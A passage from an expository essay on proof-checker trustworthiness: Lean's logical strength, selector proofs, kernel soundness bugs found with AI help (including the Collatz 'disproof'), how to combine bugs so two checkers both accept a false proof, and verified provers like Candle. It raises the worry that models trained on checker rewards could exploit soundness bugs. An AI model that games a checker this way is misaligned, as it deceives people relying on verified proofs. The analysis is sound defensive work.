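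"Infinitely many" has to mean a separate axiom "there are at least *n* inaccessibles" for each *n*, as with the individuals in higher-order logic. Any one Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these axioms. With a single axiom asserting that there are infinitely many inaccessibles, set theory would prove Lean's logic consistent, so by Gödel's theorem the two could not be equally strong.

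This result concerns Lean's logic as Carneiro described it on paper. How far people have verified Lean's checkers against that description is a separate question. Benzmüller and Kirchner add that researchers are still working out the theory of how Lean treats two expressions as equal by definition.

### Consistent logics can prove falsehoods

Suppose that T is consistent, and let T⁻ be T with the added axiom "not Con(T)", which says that T is inconsistent. If T⁻ proved False, then T would prove Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out. So T⁻ is consistent, but it falsely proves that some number codes a proof of False in T. It therefore proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T eventually stops, when in fact the program runs forever. T⁻ also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not code such a proof. This never produces a contradiction in T⁻, because a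 finite proof cannot rule out every number one at a time.

T⁻ even proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in T would also be one in T⁻. The first step of the regress, adding Con(T⁻) to T⁻, therefore produces a contradiction. The step is safe for someone who believes a theory's axioms are true, but not for someone who believes only that they are consistent.

### Why consistency is enough for the Riemann hypothesis

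For Π1 theorems, though, consistency is enough to guarantee truth. Suppose that a consistent logic T proves "every number passes the test". If some number *n* failed, running the test on *n* would yield a proof in T that *n* fails. T also proves that *n* passes, as a special case of the theorem, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore no number fails, and the theorem is true. The argument does not require T's axioms to be true of anything.

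The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a Π1 statement. It says that certain zeros of a function of complex numbers, the zeta function, all lie on one line. But in 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number *n* ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds.

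A computer can only approximate the right-hand side, so we need a test that is certain to finish. Take two numbers *n* and *k*, calculate the right-hand side to *k* decimal places, and say that the pair fails if σ(n) is larger than the result even after allowing for rounding. If the inequality is false for some *n*, the pair will fail when *k* is large enough. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true exactly when no pair fails. We can code each pair as a single number, which makes this a Π1 statement.

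Suppose someone proves the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's logic. Lagarias's theorem is ordinary mathematics, which the same logic can prove, so the logic also proves that every pair passes. If some pair failed, even one with an *n* of a million digits, a finite calculation would show it, and the logic would prove that too. Lean's logic would then be inconsistent, and so, by Carneiro's construction, would ZFC with its inaccessible cardinals. Someone who doesn't believe inaccessible cardinals exist can therefore still accept the Riemann hypothesis, so long as they believe that assuming these cardinals leads to no contradiction.

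The same reasoning applies to much of software verification. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, point out that "this program has no exploit" is a Π1 statement. They call a statement "assured" when a consistent formal system derives it. This definition is too generous in general, as T⁻ shows, but it is adequate for Π1 safety claims.

Consistency is not enough to trust a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. If the conjecture were false, the search for the next pair would at some point never end, and no finite calculation would have to reveal this. A consistent logic could therefore prove the conjecture even if it were false. Knowing that Lean's logic is as consistent as set theory does not help. Bresolin and Mamino show this with ZFC and ZFC + "not Con(ZFC)", which prove different things even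 though each is consistent exactly when the other is.

Bresolin and Mamino therefore proved a closer match. Lean's logic and ZFC with the inaccessibles prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, which is about natural numbers and sets of them. So anyone who believes those axioms of set theory should believe the twin prime conjecture if it is proved in Lean. Bresolin and Mamino used Lean to check the step that carries theorems from Werner's model of set theory over to Lean's own natural numbers. That step matters because Lean can also build a model of ZFC + "not Con(ZFC)", whose "natural numbers" include an extra object that counts, within the model, as the code of a proof of a contradiction. Second-order arithmetic covers much of everyday mathematics, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

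### Ways around the limit

Some logicians have tried to avoid the stronger logic. Dan Willard studied systems that have their own consistency as an axiom. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard's systems can remain consistent because they are weak. Some prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. Repeated multiplication produces the enormous numbers that code long formulas and proofs. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, while adding it to itself lengthens it by at most one digit, so a system that can only prove that sums exist cannot show that all the codes Gödel's argument needs exist.

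Even then, these systems prove their own consistency only for proofs in a restricted style called semantic tableaux, which does not use modus ponens. According to *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), only systems that do not prove that every number has a successor can do the same for ordinary proofs. The paper credits Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris with showing that natural systems with successors cannot. Mathematicians who use Lean or Isabelle will not give up multiplication. And because self-consistency is an axiom here, the evidence that it is harmless has to come from outside the system.

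Kornell's *On Sequents of Σ Formulas* (2017) gives up negation and implication instead. In his theories, a statement has meaning only if some procedure could verify it. Such a theory can define truth for its own statements and prove that each of its inferences preserves truth. For a proof of any given length, it can show that each line in turn is true, so the last line is not False. But it lacks the induction rule that would cover all lengths at once, so it does not prove its own consistency, though Kornell says it "very nearly does so".

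Sergei Artemov keeps PA but changes what counts as a consistency proof. He takes consistency to be the infinite series of claims "0 is not a proof of False", "1 is not a proof of False", and so on. On his account, PA proves the series if some program computes a PA proof of each claim and PA proves that the program always succeeds. He calls the program together with the proof that it succeeds a *selector proof*.

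His program relies on the fact that arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all formulas at once. Given a PA proof, the program finds the highest level of complexity in it and writes an argument that every line is true by the definition for that level. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, it is not one of the lines. The argument for PA_ω that Vardi asked about is also a selector proof, and Artemov considers it a good one.

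*Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025) argues that Con(PA) is stronger than what Hilbert meant by consistency. Some models of PA have "nonstandard" elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "every number" in Con(PA) covers those too. In some of these models, a nonstandard element counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, though it corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that a supposed barrier to self-verifying theorem provers is gone.

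Nobody disputes the mathematics, but critics doubt that it amounts to a consistency proof. Chow (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that if a series of statements counts as proved whenever each member is, then a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by any means would make the conjecture provable in elementary arithmetic. Requiring PA to prove that the program always succeeds meets this objection. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, accepted that this requirement makes a real difference but raised a more damaging problem, which is that a much cruder program also satisfies it. Given a number *n*, this program runs the checker on it. If *n* is not a proof of False, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If it is, the program uses the rule that anything follows from False to derive "*n* is not a proof of False". A weak arithmetic can prove that this always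 works for any theory with a little arithmetic in it, including an inconsistent one such as PA with the added axiom 0 = 1.

Artemov replies that a consistency proof must begin with a real mathematical argument, and that formalizing it only confirms that the argument used nothing beyond PA. The crude program has no such argument. He also points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem requires judgment about which formulas express consistency. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, keeps the same distinction and extends Artemov's construction to ZF.

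*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this condition is only "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". A selector proof therefore adds little for a proof checker. The selector program supplies a T-proof that a given file does not prove False, but a user who relies on T-proofs already trusts T and could have learned the same thing by running the checker on the file.

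Changing the provability predicate has an even greater drawback. Rosser's version, which ignores a proof of a statement if a smaller number codes a proof of its negation, lets T prove that it never accepts False. Heck points out that a very weak arithmetic also proves this of many inconsistent theories. It is enough that the theory's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

### Does the proof assume what it proves?

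The remaining option is a proof in a stronger logic, which invites an obvious objection. If the stronger logic U contains T, then any contradiction in T is also a contradiction in U, and an inconsistent U would prove Con(T) whether or not T is consistent. So the proof can reassure only people who already trust U, and they had no reason to doubt T. I see nothing in the model constructions above that would answer this objection for someone who seriously doubts arithmetic, or higher-order logic with infinity.

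 The constructions do not pretend to offer one.

The complaint has less force when T is new and U is old. Building a model requires checking every rule of the logic against it, which can expose a mistake the designer made. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which was therefore a member of itself. Trying to model this theory with ordinary sets fails. Merging all the types into one would give a type with room for a copy of every type, including the type of its own subsets, but Cantor proved that no set has room for all its subsets. The theory itself was at fault, since Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction in it within about a year. In Lean each universe belongs only to the next one up, so Carneiro's model can give each universe a larger set than the one below it.

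## How often do proof checkers fail, and does a second checker help?

A proof checker can have bugs even if its logic is consistent, and most of the leading proof assistants have had bugs that made them unsound. Stérin, a computer scientist who used an AI model to attack several checkers in 2026, counts about one such bug a year in Rocq. Paulson, who wrote the first version of Isabelle, counts about one a decade in Isabelle.

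These numbers depend on how hard people looked for bugs and which ones they chose to count, so they don't show that Rocq is ten times worse. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, which includes faults in optional features, such as the machinery that speeds up long calculations. A project that keeps no such list will seem to have a better record.

The number of bugs found in a proof checker depends on what counts as a bug, as a contradiction in Isabelle shows. In *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015), Kunčar and Popescu derived False from two definitions. The first defines a type T whose members are True and *c*, where *c* is a truth value not yet defined. The second defines *c* as the statement "T has more than one member". If *c* is true, T contains only True, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, T contains both True and False, so *c* is true. Isabelle should have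 refused this pair because each definition depends on the other, but its test for circularity did not follow dependencies through types. A count limited to errors in the rules of inference would leave this case out, even though anyone who made the two definitions could have proved any statement.

Some of the difference between Rocq and Isabelle is probably real, though. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that Isabelle/HOL and its relatives start from a few axioms and derive recursive functions and data types, such as lists and trees, from them. The derivations are laborious, but the code for them is outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot produce a false theorem. Rocq and Lean have rules for these constructions in the kernel. Paulson attributes a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

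### A three-day search

In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, look for soundness bugs in Rocq using tips from experts. In about 72 hours the model produced seven proofs of False that Rocq accepted. If each proof exploited a different bug, finding that many would have taken seven years at the earlier rate of one a year.

The model found two proofs of False that worked on nanoda and one that worked on lean4lean, both external checkers for Lean. It found none that Lean's official kernel would accept. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust. Mario Carneiro is writing lean4lean in Lean itself, along with an unfinished proof that it is correct.

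The Rocq result is much more informative than the Lean one. The seven accepted proofs of False show that Rocq had bugs. The unsuccessful search in Lean shows only that this model, with these tips, did not find any bugs in three days. Within six months, people using other AI systems had found eight bugs in Lean.

Stérin's results also show that a second checker can be useful even if it has more bugs than the first. In March, someone relying on nanoda alone could have accepted a false theorem that the official kernel would have rejected. Requiring both checkers to accept would have blocked every false proof the model found.

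### The Collatz "disproof"

The first of Lean's eight bugs became public on July 22, when the developers released a fix. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. To exploit it, an attacker had to write a *metaprogram*, a program that runs while Lean processes a file. Mathematicians use metaprograms to add notation or automate proofs, but metaprograms can also pass definitions directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Hulin's bug worked only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, where an attacker already had more direct ways to cheat.

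People who suspect a proof is dishonest therefore use a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and has a kernel in a separate process check it against the statement it was supposed to prove. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the next bug did.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the nearly century-old Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it, but it was not a valid argument about the conjecture. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of False and reported the bug.

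Four days later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. We define an *inductive type* by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. The definition is *nested* if the new type appears inside another type. We might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, so that "tree" appears inside "list of trees". To handle this definition, Lean's kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type, a copy of the list type that is only for trees.

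The problem arose when the outer type had a *phantom parameter*, meaning one that does not appear in the type's contents. An example is a type of labeled lists in which the label has no effect on what the list can contain. The label disappears when the kernel makes its copy, and the kernel did not check the label separately. A proof could therefore put a meaningless expression in the label's place and use it to make the kernel accept False.

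If Kumar had written the definition as ordinary Lean text, the front end, which translates such text for the kernel, would have checked these arguments and rejected it. He avoided this check by using a metaprogram. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, which bypasses the front end entirely. Lean is designed on the assumption that the front end may be faulty or hostile, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

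The current version of nanoda would have caught the proof, since it checked the argument that Lean's kernel ignored. But Kumar's proof also passed an older version that had an unrelated bug. A *projection* is an expression that extracts one part of a structure, such as the first number of a pair, and it records the name of the type it applies to. The old nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof used both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel never checked.

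Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

Carneiro had ported lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it had the same omission. His correctness proof did not yet cover this part of the program, and de Moura says that finishing the proof would have revealed the bug.

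### The bugs that followed

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated August 10, 2026, list the resulting fixes, which address three more definite soundness bugs and one possible one. One of the three could make comparator accept a false proof if the user ran only the official kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every mistake from this search.

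On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, about the hunt for kernel bugs. On September 14, Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) described three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models.

One of these bugs came from a shortcut in how the kernel compared expressions. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had found and combined them, so if *a* equaled *b* and *b* equaled *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal without comparing them. But its comparison method sometimes misses equalities. The kernel could therefore reject an equality early in a file and accept the same one later, depending on what it had compared in between. A specially constructed file used this inconsistency to create a definition whose parts did not match. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

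Another bug involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If a number could be extracted from a proof, two proofs of the same proposition, one containing 0 and the other 1, would give 0 = 1. Lean's kernel therefore restricts what can be extracted from a proof. But when the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not and did not apply the restriction. This time nanoda accepted the false proof too. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

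The third route went through Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. An attacker could make a counter overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. This did not affect nanoda, which is written in Rust.

That makes eight soundness bugs in less than eight weeks. All require a deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt theorems that mathematicians had already proved in Lean in the ordinary way, but they matter to people who accept proofs from strangers or AI systems.

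Discussing the Collatz case, Paulson wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere on a trailer, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He also thinks that storing proofs caused the failure in the first place, because the systems that do so are the ones that put so much into their kernels.

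His explanation of the Collatz bug is persuasive, since Isabelle/HOL keeps inductive types out of its kernel. His case against second checkers looks weaker after the bugs that followed. AI systems found those bugs, and nanoda accepted the false proof that extracted data from a proof, but it did not accept false proofs that exploited the other bugs. Running nanoda would have protected a user who received one of those proofs, even before anyone knew about the bug. A stored proof is also useful without a second checker. Hulin's bug was harmless to anyone who exported the proof and rechecked it with the same kernel in a fresh process.

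The choice of second checker also matters. An up-to-date nanoda rejects the Collatz proof but accepted the one that extracted data from a proof. The reverse was apparently true of lean4lean. Someone who ran both alongside the official kernel would have caught both proofs.

### Why independently written programs fail together

Engineers have tried this approach before. In the 1970s Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes.

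John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the failures were independent, and eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

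A made-up example shows how much this matters for proof checkers. Suppose that each of two checkers accepts a bad proof with probability 1 in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both accept it with probability

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures are shared, so that they happen on the same proofs. The shared failures alone have probability

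1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000.

The remaining failures coincide in about one in 120 million proofs, which adds little to the total. The pair fails a tenth as often as one checker, but a thousand times as often as it would if the two checkers failed independently.

Copied code is an obvious cause of shared failures, as lean4lean's port of the official kernel shows. But programs can also fail together when their authors share nothing except the task. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a checker by a randomly chosen team wrongly accepts the bad proof x. Two teams that work separately both get x wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all bad proofs, this is

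average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the result of the independent calculation. The variance is zero only if all bad proofs are equally hard to catch. Suppose that 99% of bad proofs never fool a checker, and that the other 1% each fool a given checker with probability 1 in 100. A single checker still fails on 1 bad proof in 10,000. But two checkers both fail on 1% × 1/100 × 1/100 of bad proofs, or 1 in a million, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

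Inductive types are one of these hard areas for Lean. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* is a 2026 bet on Lean's reliability by two writers who sign as Max and Thomas. In it, Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, warns that inductive types are difficult, vulnerable and still a subject of research. He also wishes that Lean had a written mathematical specification, instead of a logic that amounts to "whatever the kernel accepts". Without a specification, people who write new checkers have to consult the official kernel's code to settle doubtful cases, and may copy its mistakes as if they were rules.

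### Searching for a proof that fools both

These calculations all assume that bad proofs turn up at random. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the checker accepts, on average, one in every 10,000 bad proofs picked at random from some collection. But an adversary can search for a bad proof that both checkers accept. If the adversary finds one, both checkers will fail every time they receive it, however rare such proofs are.

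The checkers are public, so an adversary can test bogus proofs on them in private. In one published test, nanoda took 2 milliseconds to reject a small bogus proof. Suppose both checkers would wrongly accept 1 in 100 million of the adversary's proofs. At that speed, nanoda could check 100 million proofs in a little over two days on one processor. The adversary would then need to run the slower official kernel only on the few that nanoda accepted.

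It is usually faster to study the source code and find a bug in each checker. At first it may seem that two unrelated bugs are useless together. If a file exploits one checker's bug in one place and the other's bug somewhere else, each checker will reject the part meant for the other. But two versions of the toy checker show how an adversary can combine them. Suppose that checker A has all the right tests but skips the last line of every proof. Checker B reads every line, but lacks the test that a line cites only earlier lines. Consider the circular proof again:

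```
0   False -> False    E
1   False             MP 1, 0
```

Checker A accepts line 0 and skips line 1. Checker B reads line 1 but fails to detect that it cites itself. Both accept a proof of False. Since A skips the last line, the adversary can put anything there, including something B will wrongly accept. Kumar's proof worked the same way, with Lean's kernel as A and the old nanoda as B.

An adversary who uses this method has to find a bug in each checker and a way to combine them. The effort is closer to the sum of these tasks than to what multiplying two tiny probabilities would suggest. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because many pairs of bugs cannot be combined. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the nature of the Collatz bug made the combination possible, and a bug that did not leave a whole expression unchecked might not have given an attacker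 the same freedom. The notes urge people who may receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default and receives its fixes daily.

For the same reason, nanoda's success against the bugs from OpenAI's first search doesn't measure how often it would stop determined attackers. When nanoda rejects a proof that exploits Lean's kernel, we know only that this particular exploit doesn't fool nanoda. Someone trying to fool both checkers might still find a variation that works.

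The adversary could also be an AI system that nobody intended to make dishonest. Max, who has a background in cybersecurity and formal methods, worries about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. If the reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof, exploiting a soundness bug earns the same reward as proving the theorem. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their Lean bugs because people asked them to look, or found some while trying to cheat in training.

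Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether this will cause a serious deception. Max wins if, within a year of their September 2026 post, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a soundness bug or a subtle error in the statement of the theorem. Max says the Collatz proof would not have qualified, because anyone who reviewed it, including the AI model Claude, could see that it cheated.

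Thomas expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he thinks people will probably notice in time. An exploit that gets past a kernel tends to look suspicious when checked another way. For example, if someone writes out the Collatz proof's faulty definition as ordinary Lean text, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program could do this automatically for every definition in a suspicious proof. The exported proof is also only data, so investigators can examine it without running the attacker's code. Thomas is more concerned about small exploits hidden in enormous proofs, since AI models can easily write 100 million lines.

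### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers run a public website, the Lean Kernel Arena, that compares proof checkers, or kernels, on the same files. Anyone can write and submit one. According to a Lean presentation from June 2026, the aim is to find bugs that might otherwise go unnoticed, since at least one kernel must have a bug when independent kernels disagree.

Each test is an exported proof with an expected verdict, and the site shows each checker's verdict, running time and memory use. The 2-millisecond result came from Lean's *Test "bogus1"*, a 198-line file that a good checker should reject. The official kernel rejected it in 49 milliseconds and lean4lean in 128. The site also includes dummy checkers for comparison. One accepts everything, one rejects everything, one always declines to answer, and one reads the file without checking the proof. The dummy that rejects everything gets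 bogus1 right in 1 millisecond, so a fair comparison also needs valid proofs.

The exploit for a fixed bug can become a permanent test. The Collatz exploit is now in the Arena, and Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers the bug in the shortcut for comparing expressions. The repaired official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and several newer checkers all reject that file. One checker declined the file, and another stopped with an error. Running times range from a few milliseconds to more than two minutes.

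These tests can show whether a checker has repeated a known mistake, but they reveal little about mistakes that nobody has found. Comparing verdicts also can't reveal a mistake that every checker makes. The official kernel and nanoda would have agreed about the proof that wrongly extracted data, and only a third checker could have flagged it. The number of entries in the Arena is a poor guide to how likely such shared mistakes are, since a port of an existing kernel adds less protection than a new design.

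Lean users no longer have to assemble their own collection of checkers. In October 2026, Lean began to include four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche and con-ron are newer, and their developers have used formal proofs to rule out many programming errors. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, rechecks a project with all four as well as the official kernel.

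Size is now the main practical obstacle to checking a proof with more than one program, and the largest proofs are also too long for people to read. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has 2.5 million lines, while Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million and one recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments this large. His team is working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck a project in stages.

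## Which checkers have been verified down to machine code?

A second checker makes a soundness bug less dangerous, but only a proof about a checker's code can rule one out. Researchers have proved two provers, Milawa and Candle, sound down to their machine code. Milawa uses a simple logic of recursive functions, while Candle uses the full higher-order logic of HOL Light. Candle's proof developed from one that Harrison began in 2006.

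### Harrison's model of HOL Light

Harrison's two consistency proofs for HOL Light are almost identical. One leaves out the axiom of infinity, and the other uses an extra axiom about sets. Both interpret each type as a set and check the rules of inference one by one. They differ in the set that represents the individuals and in a last step that checks the axiom of infinity. The version without infinity still matters because a mistake in renaming variables, the kind of bug that worried Harrison most, would produce a contradiction there too.

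The most intricate renaming happens when the kernel replaces a type variable α with a particular type. For example, a function might accept a truth value *x* and always return the same object of type α, also named *x*. HOL Light treats the two as different variables because their types differ. If the kernel replaced α with the type of truth values without renaming anything, the two variables would become one, and the function would return its input. The kernel has to detect the clash and rename one of them. Harrison found no mistake in how HOL Light does this.

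However, Harrison's proof was about a model of the kernel that he had written by hand in HOL Light's logic, not about the OCaml program itself. Careful reading was the only check that the model matched the program. Most of the kernel's functions translate almost line by line. The code for replacing type variables was harder to translate because it uses exceptions, which interrupt a calculation when something goes wrong. It also saves time by testing whether two expressions occupy the same place in memory. Harrison's model returned a special value in place of an exception and omitted the memory test.

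The model also left out OCaml's quirks, including one that Harrison knew mattered. OCaml at the time let programs change the characters of an existing string. HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings, and its names for True and False are T and F. A program could in principle prove T and then change the T in the finished theorem to F.

### Adding definitions

The biggest omission was the rules for definitions, so the model could not reveal errors in those rules. Users of a prover add definitions all the time, and a bad one can cause a contradiction. Harrison reports that early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, accepted definitions that mentioned a type variable missing from the new constant's type. Suppose we define a truth value *c* as "any two members of the type α are equal". The rules let us replace α with any type. A type with one member makes *c* true, and the type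 of truth values makes *c* false, so True equals False.

*HOL with Definitions* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2014) extended Harrison's proof to definitions of constants and types. A user defines a type by selecting the members of an existing type that have some property, and must first prove that at least one member has it because HOL does not allow empty types. The proof interprets the new type as the corresponding subset. The paper also simplified the argument about renaming, which had taken up about 60% of Harrison's script on the meaning of formulas. Its proof first gives every variable a different name, which makes simple replacement safe.

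Kumar and colleagues worked in HOL4, another prover for the same logic. Harrison had added the large universe of sets to his logic as an axiom, but they made it a hypothesis of their theorem: if a universe of sets has certain properties, then everything provable in HOL is true in it. Anyone who reads the theorem can see this assumption, and it cannot affect other proofs in HOL4.

They also showed how much of the hypothesis HOL4 can prove by itself. Let each natural number represent the set of positions of the 1s in its binary form. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s in positions 0 and 2, so it represents the set {0, 2}. The number 0 represents the empty set. This universe has unions, pairs, sets of all subsets and almost everything else the theorem requires. But a number has only finitely many 1s, so the universe contains no infinite set, and the existence of one remains an assumption.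 Gödel's theorem is the reason, since a complete universe constructed inside HOL would let HOL prove its own consistency.

The journal version, *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016), also leaves the choice of universe open. Isabelle needs a further extension because it lets users give one constant different definitions at different types. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, 2020) presents the first machine-checked consistency proof for higher-order logic with this feature. Researchers have since verified a program that tests such definitions for circularity, which Isabelle failed to detect in Kunčar and Popescu's example.

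### From a logic to a program

Kumar and colleagues rewrote HOL Light's kernel as a set of functions in HOL4's logic. They followed the OCaml code closely, but represented exceptions and changes to memory explicitly. They proved that each function, given legitimate types, formulas and theorems, produces only legitimate ones. An automatic tool translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language from the same family as OCaml, and produced a proof for each function that the CakeML version computes the same result.

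CakeML's developers verified its compiler in HOL4. They proved that the machine code behaves only in ways the source program could, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory or another resource. The compiler is also a function in HOL4's logic, so HOL4 can run it by logical inference and produce a theorem that it compiles a particular source program to particular bytes. Combined with the compiler's correctness theorem, this lets researchers carry what they have proved about the source program over to those bytes.

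In *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Abrahamsson (2022) first used these tools for a simple proof checker. It reads finished proofs in OpenTheory, a file format shared by several HOL provers, passes each step to the verified kernel and reports whether the proof is valid. The guarantee extends to the checker's machine code.

### How Candle protects its kernel

Unlike a program that only reads proof files, HOL Light runs its users' code, because they write tactics as programs that run alongside the kernel. A full proof of correctness therefore has to show that no user's program, even a malicious one, can create a false theorem. Kumar and colleagues listed this proof as unfinished work in 2014. Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell completed it in 2022 with Candle, which runs HOL Light's kernel and interactive environment on CakeML.

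LCF-style provers rely on the programming language to stop code outside the kernel from making values of the type "theorem". Candle adds its own check before running a user's code. It infers the types and rejects any code that would construct a theorem directly or write to an output channel reserved for the kernel. It then compiles the code to machine code and runs it, so the verified compiler is part of the prover and is used every time the user enters a command.

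The central proof covers every value in the running program. Abrahamsson and his co-authors call a value safe if every type, formula and theorem inside it is legitimate, and they proved that safe code acting on safe values produces only safe values. Most operations only copy or move values, so those cases are routine. The important case is a call to a kernel function, where the earlier theorems about the kernel apply.

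The mathematical definition of how CakeML programs run contains almost no information about types, so the proof could not assume, for example, that a kernel function expecting a formula would receive one. The developers solved this by inserting a test at the start of such functions. The test allows the proof to establish that the argument has the expected type, and the compiler removes the test as dead code.

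### What Candle's theorem states

In words, the final theorem has four parts:

- At the start, Candle's machine code is in memory and the processor is about to execute its first instruction.
- The program never gets stuck because of a type error, such as an attempt to use a number as a function.
- It may finish, run forever, or stop early because it has run out of resources.
- Whenever it writes to the kernel's reserved channel, the text represents a statement and a list of definitions, and the statement follows from those definitions by the rules of higher-order logic.

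The reserved channel is necessary because users can make Candle print anything. A program can print "False is a theorem" without proving it, and users can also replace the code that normally displays formulas. The kernel therefore has its own printing function, whose output is unambiguous but hard to read. For the theorem that True holds, it prints

```
(Sequent nil (Const T (Tyapp bool)))
```

followed by the definition of T and the other types and constants involved.

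The last part of the theorem concerns implementation correctness, which is about what follows from the rules rather than what is true. It does not need the hypothesis about a universe with an infinite set, which is necessary only for the further conclusion that the rules prove nothing false. Candle is therefore a practical example of what Gödel's theorem leaves possible. A proof in HOL4, using no new axiom, establishes that the machine code of a program for HOL4's own kind of logic obeys the rules.

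### What Candle's theorem assumes

The first part of the theorem assumes that someone has loaded the right bytes into memory and that the processor behaves like the proof's model of an x86-64 processor. The user must also trust that HOL4 checked the proof correctly.

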